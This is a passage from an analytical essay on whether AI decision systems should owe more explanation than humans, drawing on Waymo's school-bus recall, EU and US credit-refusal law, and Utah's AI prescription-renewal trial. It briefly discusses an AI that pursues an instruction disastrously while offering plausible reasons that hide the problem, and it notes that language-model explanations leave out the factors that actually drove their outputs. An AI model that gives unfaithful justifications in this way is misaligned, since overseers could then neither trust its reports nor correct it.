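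Waymo installed the repair between 5 and 17 November and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. By then police had issued 12 citations, though no car had hit anyone. The company believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But Austin's school district told NHTSA that five more incidents occurred in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

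One of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It then prompted a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). The repair could not have prevented that, however good the explanation behind it was.

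In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations had happened after the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

None of this would appear in a table of crashes, because nobody crashed. A passenger who looked up Waymo's record in October 2025 would have found excellent figures that mostly reflected earlier software. Discarding the old miles after every update would be too strict, since most of the software stays the same and a company that has fixed many faults has probably learned something about testing. But no formula can determine how many of the old miles still count. That depends on what changed, which the company's engineers know but passengers don't.

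A pilot has to qualify again to fly a new type of aircraft, but nobody expects the training to make her forget what a runway light means. People do sometimes change suddenly, after a stroke or when they start a new medicine, which is partly why pilots have regular medical examinations. Driverless cars need similar checks for sudden changes after each update.

### Hill's objection

Hill uses this difference to argue against the second premise of the double standard argument, that if AI is as transparent as people are, it is a mistake to ask for more. He is willing to grant that the two are equally transparent, but he thinks what matters is what lies behind the part that nobody can see.

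In humans, he argues, the hidden processes evolved slowly and in similar environments, so they are much the same in everyone and we have had a long time to observe them. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on very different data for different purposes. The level of transparency that is enough for humans may therefore be too low for AI. Two drivers who are equally unable to explain themselves could still pose different risks. Parents can warn a child about drivers who are drunk, in a hurry or looking at their phones, but until the autumn of 2025 they would not have thought to warn her about a driverless taxi that stops for a school bus, waits, and then sets off while the red lights are still flashing.

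Hill's main example, which is far more extreme, is the worry raised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others that a powerful AI might carry out an innocent instruction in a disastrous way, such as by turning the whole universe into paper clips. No human expert would do that, however little she knew about her own motives. If the AI could also give plausible reasons afterwards, as people do, that would make matters worse by hiding what ought to alarm us. Hill similarly argues that people will go on being racist in familiar ways, but AI may discover new ways of being racist and new places to hide them.

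He denies that this is a double standard. The same rule applies to humans and AI, but AI does worse under it. If some humans had minds that varied as widely and changed as fast as AI does, he says, we shouldn't trust them with our decisions either.

This objection is strong, and the school buses are enough to support it even if Bostrom is wrong. But it treats AI as a single class. All 3,067 of the recalled cars were running software with the same fault, so they were much more alike than 3,067 human drivers would be. The variety Hill describes is between different systems and between versions of the same system. He accepts that the difference might disappear if there were only one kind of AI, which changed slowly and which people had watched for a long time. So his objection is strongest for a new system and gets weaker as the system ages, unless its developers keep changing it.

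### Whether people are so predictable

People can also surprise those who rely on them. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board, including himself. He held a valid licence and medical certificate, and had hidden his mental illness from the airline. Nobody who shared the cockpit with him that morning recognised what he was about to do, even though their minds were supposedly similar to his.

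This is a serious problem for the claim that human opacity is safe, but less of one for the claim that it is familiar. Nobody foresaw what this pilot would do, but people have always known that illness can make someone dangerous, which is why pilots have medical examinations. European regulators understood at once what kind of thing had happened, so they could recommend within days that two people stay in the cockpit at all times.

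Driverless cars are becoming more familiar. Jang compared the mix of crashes in federal data on driverless cars with the mix among human drivers. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, the driverless car was standing still 65 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for human-driven cars. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless cars' crashes as of human drivers' crashes.

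These findings come from a single researcher's preprint and rely partly on a language model's reading of companies' accounts of collisions. But they show that errors can differ from human ones and still be predictable. Someone who knows these figures would expect a driverless taxi to be hit from behind more often than it hits anyone, and could plan for that. Hill's objection concerns errors that nobody expects, and careful record-keeping gradually leaves fewer of them.

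Records help less if the company can't correct the faults they reveal. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its cars because they might slow down for a flooded lane on a fast road but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In June it recalled nearly 3,900 because some had failed to recognise closed ramps and roadworks on freeways. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The cars' excellent crash record on city streets had not revealed the problem with roadworks, and Waymo had known about it for six months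 without eliminating it.

### Finding the odd errors

Hill concludes that AI should be more transparent than people. But if AI makes unfamiliar errors, that is mainly a reason to look for them, and asking for explanations may not be the best way to find them. If engineers had asked Waymo's software to explain ten thousand ordinary stops, they would probably have learned nothing about how it behaved around school buses.

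Testing can find errors that nobody thought to ask about. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to design something like a driving test for machines. They tested Autoware.Universe, a free driving program, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It showed only 6 of the 14 skills they tested for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as an average human driver. They also found dangerous situations that nobody had known the program couldn't handle.

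Autoware's code is public, but these weaknesses were found only when somebody made it drive. That is good evidence that access to a system's workings isn't enough. It is weaker evidence that testing would be enough for Waymo, because testers can find plenty of faults in a program that crashes every 330 miles, whereas Waymo's fault appeared only with a particular release and a particular kind of vehicle. A tester would have had to think of trying a school bus, and an examiner who had tested only human drivers would have had no reason to suspect that a car able to stop for a school bus might not wait.

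The school-bus case suggests how testing and explanation complement each other. Waymo first learned of the problem by monitoring its cars on the road, when one slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus on 22 September and then carried on. Its engineers worked out the cause afterwards, which they needed to do to fix it. Hill's objection therefore supports a demand for causal explanations, but mainly by the engineers and investigators who can act on them, since a passenger gains little from hearing why her taxi has stopped at a red light.

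### One fault in every car

People mostly make mistakes independently of one another. Suppose 3,000 drivers meet an unusual road sign, and each has a one in a thousand chance of misreading it. About three will misread it. Now suppose 3,000 cars run the same software, and there is a one in a thousand chance that the software can't read the sign. The average number of mistakes is the same, but either all the cars make the mistake or none do. The three Waymos that entered the same closed construction area are a small example.

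Zerilli and colleagues answer worries about scale by comparing AI to a supreme court, whose decisions bind a whole country. The comparison is fair, but it helps their opponents. A supreme court has several judges, hears both sides and publishes its reasons, and it has these safeguards largely because its mistakes would affect so many people. If a fleet of driverless taxis resembles a supreme court, its operator should have to explain much more than an individual driver does.

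Courts and driverless taxis also make mistakes in different ways. When a court adopts a bad rule, the judges meant to adopt it, and lawyers can read it and object before the next case. Nobody at Waymo decided that its cars should drive past stopped school buses. Thousands of cars followed this rule without anyone having stated it, and people discovered it by watching what the cars did.

Scale also has a considerable advantage, because one repair reaches every car. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, faster than any driving instructor could retrain 3,000 people. According to the NTSB, five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the same school bus on the January morning when the remote assistant gave the wrong answer, and no software update can correct their drivers.

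But the advantage depends on finding the right cause. The two regulators now dealing with Waymo have asked for different kinds of evidence. NHTSA wants to establish what caused the school-bus incidents that followed the repair. California's Department of Motor Vehicles will keep the cars off the state's freeways until the company shows that it has corrected the problem (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo had already taken corrective action after similar incidents in May, so the department has good reason to want proof on the road as well as an explanation.

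## A refused credit application and the legal right to reasons

An explanation can often help someone who has been refused credit. She may find a mistake in her records, or learn what to change before she applies again. American law requires lenders to give her reasons whether a loan officer or a model turned her down. In the European Union, some of the strongest rights to an explanation apply only when a machine made the decision, which looks like the double standard that Zerilli and colleagues object to.

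### A contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian woman identified in court papers as CK applied for a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The phone company refused because the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy in an automated credit check. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the check. The firm went to court, claiming that its method was a trade secret.

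The score the firm had already sent CK showed very good credit standing, which didn't fit the phone company's conclusion that she couldn't afford €10 a month. The firm's only explanation was that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". A federal court ruled in October 2019 that this explanation was not enough. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the firm had done its duty, although the firm had told CK nothing more. CK then took the city to court.

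That court asked an expert what CK would need. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The firm would also have to supply at least 25 comparable assessments of other people so that she could check that all this was true, according to Richard de la Tour (2024), in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. He was the advocate general, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) before it rules.

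The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data, and that a firm must give one even if its method is complicated.

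The judges also held that neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would count as an explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Zerilli and colleagues also think that a description of the machine's inner workings is the wrong kind of explanation for a borrower. The judges suggested that the firm could instead tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is called a counterfactual explanation.

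The judgment protects CK less well against a false explanation. The words "actually applied" do require a faithful explanation, and the judges said that the firm must account for any difference between the score it sent her and the one behind the refusal. But Richard de la Tour had gone further and thought CK should get enough information to check for herself that the stated method and criteria had led to the result. The judges did not repeat that test, and she would find it hard to check a plain summary without the formula.

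The CJEU's answer on trade secrets partly makes up for this. A firm that claims secrecy has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU ruled out Austria's approach, which generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that consumers still have no direct right to learn how an agency weighs their data. Even so, CK is better off than Eric Loomis, whose judges never found out how COMPAS weighed his arrests. An official who can compare the explanation with the real calculation is also probably more useful to her than a formula and 25 strangers' credit records.

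The case went back to Vienna more than five years after the first ruling in CK's favour. Few people would fight that long over a phone contract. Two weeks after the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote about it to the trade body for financial services firms. The letter may help customers who would never sue.

### When European law asks more of a machine

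CK's right to an explanation depends on Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. Companies may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person consents. Where they rely on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene, and can give her point of view and contest the decision. These rules would not have applied if an employee of the phone company had disliked CK's address and refused her on a hunch.

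A company might try to escape these duties by having an employee approve every score. The CJEU made that harder in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. A lender that treats the score as one factor among many may still fall outside the rule. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, argues that the word "solely" and the requirement of serious effects limit how useful the right is.

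The EU's AI Act covers some of the decisions that this leaves out. Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most that assess creditworthiness. They can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, even if a human had the final say. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported. It is less clear whether Article 86 is postponed too, because it is in a different chapter from most of those duties but depends on the same definition of a high-risk system.

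The CJEU justifies the special rights by citing the "particular risks" of automated processing. One such risk is that an agency may sell scores on the same person to many companies, so a single error can hurt her applications to both a phone company and a bank. The employee who dislikes her address affects only his own customers. This difference justifies asking more of credit agencies, but not asking nothing of the employee, since his customer has just as much use for an explanation.

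### The American rule for loan officers and models

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B implements it. A lender who refuses an application must state the specific, principal reasons. These reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor", as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) quotes the rule. The wording fits both a loan officer who considers an application and a model that scores it.

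According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a lender can't just tell an applicant that she failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. But it doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against her, so a reason as short as "length of residence" is enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, doesn't require a fixed number of reasons but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

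The same standard applies to people and AI, and it is stricter on people than the double standard argument implies. Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant because he looks scruffy, but writes that his debts are too high. Even if his debts are high enough to justify the refusal, she has broken the rule, because she must give the reason she acted on. The rule is hard to enforce because she may sincerely believe she refused him over his debts, and the bank can't rerun her decision as it could a model's.

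Lenders must still give accurate reasons under Regulation B, but they now have less cause to fear that the CFPB will check. In 2022 and 2023 the agency issued two guidance documents on complex credit models. Lenders could not pick reasons from its sample checklist unless those were the real ones. They also had to disclose factors that might surprise the applicant, such as data that credit files don't usually contain (Compliance Alliance). On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both documents along with dozens of others. It said in the Federal Register (2025) that it was cutting back enforcement and would issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on businesses.

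A second change took effect on 21 July 2026. It kept the duty to give reasons but abolished the "effects test", according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which campaigns for borrowers and opposes the change. Under the old test, people could challenge a neutral-looking practice that excluded more applicants of one race or sex, unless the lender had a legitimate need that it couldn't meet in a less harmful way. They now have to show that the lender discriminated on purpose. A lawsuit seeks to overturn the new rule, and other laws still allow challenges based on effects in some cases, particularly over mortgages.

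The two protections dealt with different problems. An immigrant whose refusal letter cites "length of residence" has received a true reason, but she can't tell from one letter whether that factor shuts out immigrants in general. If statistics later show that it does, she will find it harder to do anything about it.

### One refusal in three forms

In this invented example, Maria applies for a car loan. The lender's model starts everyone at 50 points, adds or subtracts points for four factors, and approves anyone who reaches 46. Maria scores 41.

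| Factor | Maria's record | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | 50 |
| Income | $38,000 | +12 |
| Debts | 45% of income | −9 |
| Missed payments in the past year | Two | −8 |
| Time at current address | Five months | −4 |
| Total | | 41 |

The lender could send her this table, or the kind of letter a loan officer writes: "We refused your application because of your missed payments and the size of your debts compared with your income." It could also send a counterfactual explanation: "You would have got the loan if you had missed no payments, or if your debts had been below 30 per cent of your income."

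Suppose that one of the missed payments belongs to another woman with the same name. All three versions would prompt Maria to check her payment record and have it corrected. The letter doesn't show whether the correction would get her the loan. She could phone the loan officer, if there was one, but he would be guessing about his own judgement. The counterfactual gives her a target for her debts, but it covers only the case in which both missed payments are removed. From the table she can work out that each missed payment took four points off her score, so the correction would bring her to 45, one point short of approval.

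The table also shows that Maria's recent move counted against her. She moved five months ago to take a better job, so she might reasonably dispute this. The other two versions don't mention her address. The letter gives only the main reasons, and the counterfactual leaves the address out because four more points would not have been enough on their own.

All three explanations should be faithful, but in different ways. Regulation B requires the letter to name the factors that most affected the decision. The table has to show the points the model used. A lender can copy these from a simple model but would have to estimate them for a neural network, and the estimates could be wrong. The counterfactual has to describe a change that would alter the model's decision, which the lender can check by rerunning the model with that change.

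A counterfactual can be true but useless. If every extra $2,000 of income adds a point, Maria would also have got the loan by earning $10,000 more. A lender could truthfully tell her only this, and she would never learn about the other woman's missed payment. The CJEU said a statement like this could be enough for CK, but it didn't say which changes the firm should mention. A sensible rule would be to start with the factors that hurt the applicant most and those she could correct.

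None of the three justifies the refusal. They show that Maria lost four points for having been at her address only five months, but not that she should have. Regulation B entitles her to the reasons but not to a review of the decision. If a European lender had left the decision entirely to the model, she could have contested the lost points with a person who had the power to reconsider.

### Whether public bodies need a special rule for AI

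Most legal systems require a public body to give reasons when it refuses somebody a permit or a benefit. Jacob Livingston Slosser, Henrik Palmer Olsen and Thomas Hildebrandt argue in Verfassungsblog's *Thoughts on the Black Box* (2022) that the same duty should apply when the body uses AI, "no more, no less". They say reasons exist so that people can appeal, and an applicant needs to know the legal basis of the decision to do that. Caseworkers rarely state how much each criterion weighed, so a program shouldn't have to either. A single standard also keeps the agency fully responsible and requires it to answer questions in ordinary language, however it reached the decision.

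They propose a test modelled on Alan Turing's, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by their written answers. A caseworker and a program would each draft a decision on the same application. A senior official, who doesn't know which draft is which, would choose the more convincing one and finalise it. They intend the test only for routine decisions with many similar precedents.

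The proposal rewards drafts for being convincing, and language models are good at writing convincing explanations that leave out what influenced the models' output. That may not matter if the official checks the reasons against the file and the law and adopts them as her own, but it may matter a great deal if she has too many drafts to check carefully.

A more basic difficulty is that the standard for human explanations may be too low. Slosser and colleagues say that a typical refusal contains standard text setting out the rules and a vague statement that the applicant did not meet the criteria. They admit that their approach could make this practice permanent. In *How is ‘transparency’ understood by legal scholars and the machine learning community?*, Yeung and Weller (2018) expect an explanation to include the factors the decision-maker considered, how much weight each received and how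 they led to the decision, because without these nobody can judge whether the decision was legally justified. If caseworkers met that standard, a table like Maria's would be ordinary.

Other writers doubt that a letter giving reasons is as useful when a program made the decision. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) argues that the duty to give reasons is partly meant to influence the person who decides. A caseworker writing out her reasons may discover that she has none and change her mind. When separate software writes the letter after a model has produced its result, writing the letter can't improve that result. This suggests that agencies need some other way to catch the mistakes that a caseworker might have noticed while writing.

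Letters about individual decisions can also leave out what is wrong with the whole system. Smith thinks that an explanation of one refused benefit may reveal nothing about biased data or the influence of the company that supplied the software. For example, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income across the year, so people with irregular work received demands for money they didn't owe. A letter that gave "your income" as the reason would have been accurate but not much help. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) notes that explaining the decisions showed that Robodebt applied rules it should not have applied. Citizens could understand the averaging without technical detail, but somebody had to tell them about it.

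Some laws already require this kind of extra disclosure. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) lists France's special rules for algorithmic decisions by public bodies among the sources of a legal duty to explain. Under these rules, a person affected by a decision can ask how much the algorithm contributed to it, which data it used, where the data came from and how it weighted them in that person's case. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) cites an American case with similar reasoning, in which teachers could not exercise their right to due process because they lacked a program's source code, decision rules and assumptions.

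These duties are less of a double standard than they appear. A caseworker applies rules that are usually published, so a lawyer can read them and object. Yeung and Weller describe secret laws, which people could not have discovered in advance, as the opposite of the rule of law. The weights in a benefits program do much the same job as the caseworker's rules, so an agency that publishes the weights is treating the program as it already treats its staff. An applicant would then get the same kind of letter whether a caseworker or the program handled the application, and anyone could examine the rules behind it.

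### Where people may keep their reasons to themselves

The law lets people make many decisions without giving reasons. Most juries don't have to explain their verdicts, and a landlord can often choose between two tenants without telling the rejected one why. Even officials sometimes have little to explain. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) reports that American agencies must publicly explain a new policy, but under the more deferential standard of review they only have to show that a decision wasn't arbitrary. Some national security decisions may need no explanation at all.

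Decision-makers can lose this freedom. The same paper notes that in employment, housing and jury selection, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or gender can be enough to require the decision-maker to explain it. A landlord who doesn't have to give reasons for rejecting one tenant may therefore have to give them if his rejections disproportionately exclude one race.

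The law requires some human experts to explain their decisions, so the claim that they need not is false as a general rule. Lenders in the United States and public officials in most countries owe reasons, and the lenders' reasons have to be the real ones. Nobody has to explain how their brain produced a decision, but the CJEU did not demand the equivalent from Dun & Bradstreet when it said that a formula was no explanation. CK won roughly what an American borrower can already ask of a loan officer, except that an authority can check the firm's answer against its calculation.

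## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals and the question of accountability

Lenders have to tell applicants why they were refused, but doctors usually renew a prescription on request and seldom explain the decision. Utah is now testing an AI system that renews prescriptions, on terms much like those for a newly qualified doctor. The trial raises the question of who is accountable for a mistake, which the double standard argument tends to overlook.

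### What the system may do

In January 2026 Utah announced that Doctronic, a New York company, would use AI to renew prescriptions for people in the state. State and federal law don't technically allow this. Utah waived its own requirements, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

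The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms of the trial. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. It runs for 12 months, and the state may extend it once for up to another 12. A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The system checks her prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. It then asks about the drug's effectiveness and side effects, and about her other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list of about 190 drugs covered common treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes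 and depression, as well as some blood thinners.

The system must refer the patient to a physician if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if her information conflicts, or if her case is complicated or falls outside the guidelines. She can ask for a physician at any point, and so can the pharmacist. Physicians check the system's decisions in three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
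|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

The agreement sets the first threshold at 250 patients in all, an average of little more than one for each drug on the list. If the system makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, the chance that 250 patients include no such mistake is 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent, so the first stage would probably miss it. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* instead gives the threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which would be a much stronger test.

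But state officials treat the number as a minimum and want to see consistent safety before they allow the second stage. In October 2026, a physician still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

Doctronic must report every month how many requests the system accepted and refused, how many of those requests physicians reviewed, and how often the physicians agreed with the system. It must also report complaints and any harm it learns of. The company promises to log every decision point, "ensuring full traceability of the clinical reasoning process". Such a log can record the system's questions and the patient's answers, but it may not show why the system approved a renewal, because language models' explanations often leave out factors that influenced their output.

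### How often physicians agreed

Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care cases in which, by its account, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 per cent of the time. The AI's leading diagnosis matched in only 81 per cent of cases. Treatment plans presumably matched more often because different mild illnesses often get the same treatment. Two of the company's founders co-wrote the study. It covered patients with new complaints, so it shows little about renewals.

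TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes five months of results that the state has since released from the trial itself. Of every 1,000 requests, the system recommended renewal for 720 and referred 280 to a physician. The physicians agreed with about 655 of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 65. They considered about 87 of the referrals overcautious.

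If the system had worked alone, those 65 renewals would have gone straight to the pharmacy, though most might have done no harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that after about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated the risk in disagreements as minor to moderate at worst. Officials did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The reviewing physicians also relied on the information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a symptom, they could easily miss it too, and the case would count as agreement.

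The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the trial. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement, because the dose may need adjusting or the drug may have stopped working. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician has to decide whether the drug caused it.

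State officials refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They said a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the trial already met the normal standard of care. That was a good reason not to stop the first stage, but it doesn't apply to the third, when physicians will review at most a tenth of the renewals.

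### The state's own double standard argument

Critics also objected that the system could renew a drug without seeing the patient's full medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that requiring the record would hold AI to a standard that several ordinary ways of getting a renewal don't meet. A Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill using only the pharmacy's own records. Online doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met, and a clinician covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little individual review.

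This is the double standard argument applied to information instead of explanations. Officials themselves noticed its weakness. The pharmacist can talk to the patient and may remember her, and an emergency doctor can examine her, while the AI has only a typed conversation. Officials also acknowledged that records matter most for long-term illness, which is what the trial covers. As a compromise, they recommended that Doctronic offer to fetch the record or arrange a free video appointment, and ask patients who declined both for a reason.

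They wanted stricter rules for some drugs. They proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, from the list of drugs the system could renew, and requiring the system to ask about signs of bleeding before renewing a blood thinner. By November the state had dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

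### A licence for software

Some people want to go further and license clinical AI as a practitioner. TechTarget reports that Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, called for a licensing framework in the journal *Health Affairs*. The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved it. A licence modelled on a doctor's would require the system to pass an examination and practise under supervision, and a regulator could revoke the licence, all of which Utah's agreement includes in rough form.

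The examination is the weakest. Doctronic in effect wrote and graded its own, though a regulator could write one with cases the company had never seen. Even then, a pass would show less than it does for a doctor, because software may have one ability without the others that usually accompany it in people.

Supervised practice and audit transfer well from doctors to software. Few experienced doctors have a colleague check every renewal, and their records seldom include every question they asked. Permission is also easier to withdraw, because Utah can end the agreement at any time for any reason, while a doctor would be entitled to a hearing. But the regulator would have to decide how much the software could change before it needed a new licence. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, warns of "scope creep", in which a company alters an accepted tool without facing the same scrutiny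 again.

Patients also learn something about a doctor from her credentials. Beger (2025), in *Not someone, but something*, points out that clinicians have taken an oath, patients can question them, and somebody will answer for the decision. A doctor who realises after work that she approved the wrong drug may phone the patient, because she would feel terrible if she didn't and could lose her career. Software will warn the patient only if somebody has built a procedure for doing so.

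Utah's agreement weakens these ties for people as well. Each renewal names a prescriber, but the state has promised not to discipline a clinician who only lends his name to the AI's renewals and never deals with the patient. A physician who actually reviews a renewal still seems accountable for it. As reviews become rarer, more patients will receive pills under the name of someone who made no decision and whose licence is not at risk. In a newer Utah trial with a similar arrangement, an app from Nolla Health has prescribed acne creams and gels since October 2026. Each prescription carries a clinician's name, although no person writes it. That company did consult the licensing board first, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

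### Whether a machine needs sanctions

If a doctor renews a drug that she should have stopped, her patient can sue her and the licensing board can suspend her. Defenders of stricter standards for AI argue that these penalties give her strong reason to be careful, so patients can do without a causal explanation of her decisions. An AI system can't be ashamed or lose its livelihood, so they say patients need some other protection, such as being able to see how it decides.

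Zerilli and colleagues answer that punishment restrains motives that machines lack. Fear of losing her licence may stop a doctor from rushing through renewals before lunch, but software isn't tempted to rush. In their view, sanctions only bring people up to a standard that machines already meet.

They are right that punishing software would achieve nothing. But they acknowledge that sanctions do more than create incentives, and the other purposes don't depend on the wrongdoer's motives. A patient who spends a month in hospital needs money whether or not the prescriber had any motive. A finding of fault can also clear other people, such as the pharmacist who handed over the pills. A board may stop a conscientious surgeon from operating because his hands have begun to shake, and software that often misses drug interactions should stop prescribing for the same reason.

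The people who build the software do have motives. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and has to find a physician for every case the system refers, so each referral costs it money whether or not it was needed. The office wrote that it wasn't rushing to reduce overcaution, but Doctronic has a financial reason to reduce it. If the company made the system slightly less cautious for that reason, the system's decisions would reflect the company's motives even though the software has none of its own.

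This answers Zerilli and colleagues, but it also makes the accountability reply a weaker reason to demand explanations from AI. If patients can do without a doctor's causal explanation because she is accountable for the result, they should also be able to do without one from software whose company is accountable for its results. Being able to hold the company to account would then matter more to them than seeing inside the system.

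The evidence on accountability is mixed. The agreement leaves injured patients free to seek any legal remedy against Doctronic. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the company has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard of accountability as a physician, though the agreement doesn't list carrying insurance as an obligation. Insurers also normally pay only when the company is legally liable, which a court decides. Officials found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater. In May they proposed deleting the liability claim and lifting the cap for renewals. Mello considers the contract unclear about who is accountable if the AI injures a patient.

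### One wrong renewal under two rules

The legal rule determines whether a patient needs an explanation to hold the company to account. In an invented example, Ruth, who is 71, takes apixaban, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat. She has started taking ibuprofen for a sore knee, and the drug makes bleeding more likely. She bought it without a prescription, so it doesn't appear in Surescripts. Her stools have turned black, a sign of bleeding in the stomach. The system renews her apixaban for 90 days, and two weeks later she is in hospital with a serious bleed and a bill for $40,000.

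Under the law of negligence, which normally governs claims against doctors, Ruth has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and failed to act with reasonable care, and that this failure caused her injury. Strict liability does not require her to show carelessness. In the simple form considered here, the company pays if it issued a renewal that it should not have issued and the renewal injured her. The log of her conversation could show any of three things:

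| What the log shows | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| The system never asked about bleeding or painkillers | Ruth has to show that a careful prescriber would have asked | The company pays |
| It asked, she reported both, and it renewed the drug anyway | Ruth has to show that a careful prescriber would have intervened | The company pays |
| It asked, and she answered no to both | Ruth probably loses | It depends on whether a renewal counts as wrong when the patient's answers supported it |

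Under either rule, Ruth also has to show that the renewal caused the bleed. The company might argue that she still had old pills left and would have bled anyway. Her lawyer might answer that a careful prescriber would have told her to stop the ibuprofen and see a doctor that day. These arguments are about Ruth's body and good medical practice, so nobody has to examine the software to settle them.

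To prove negligence, she usually does need to know what went wrong, but how much she needs to know depends on whose conduct the court examines. In the second possibility, the system ignored her answers. If the court judges the company as it would a physician, an expert can read the log and testify that no competent prescriber would have sent that renewal. It doesn't matter why the software sent it, just as it wouldn't matter whether a doctor was tired or distracted.

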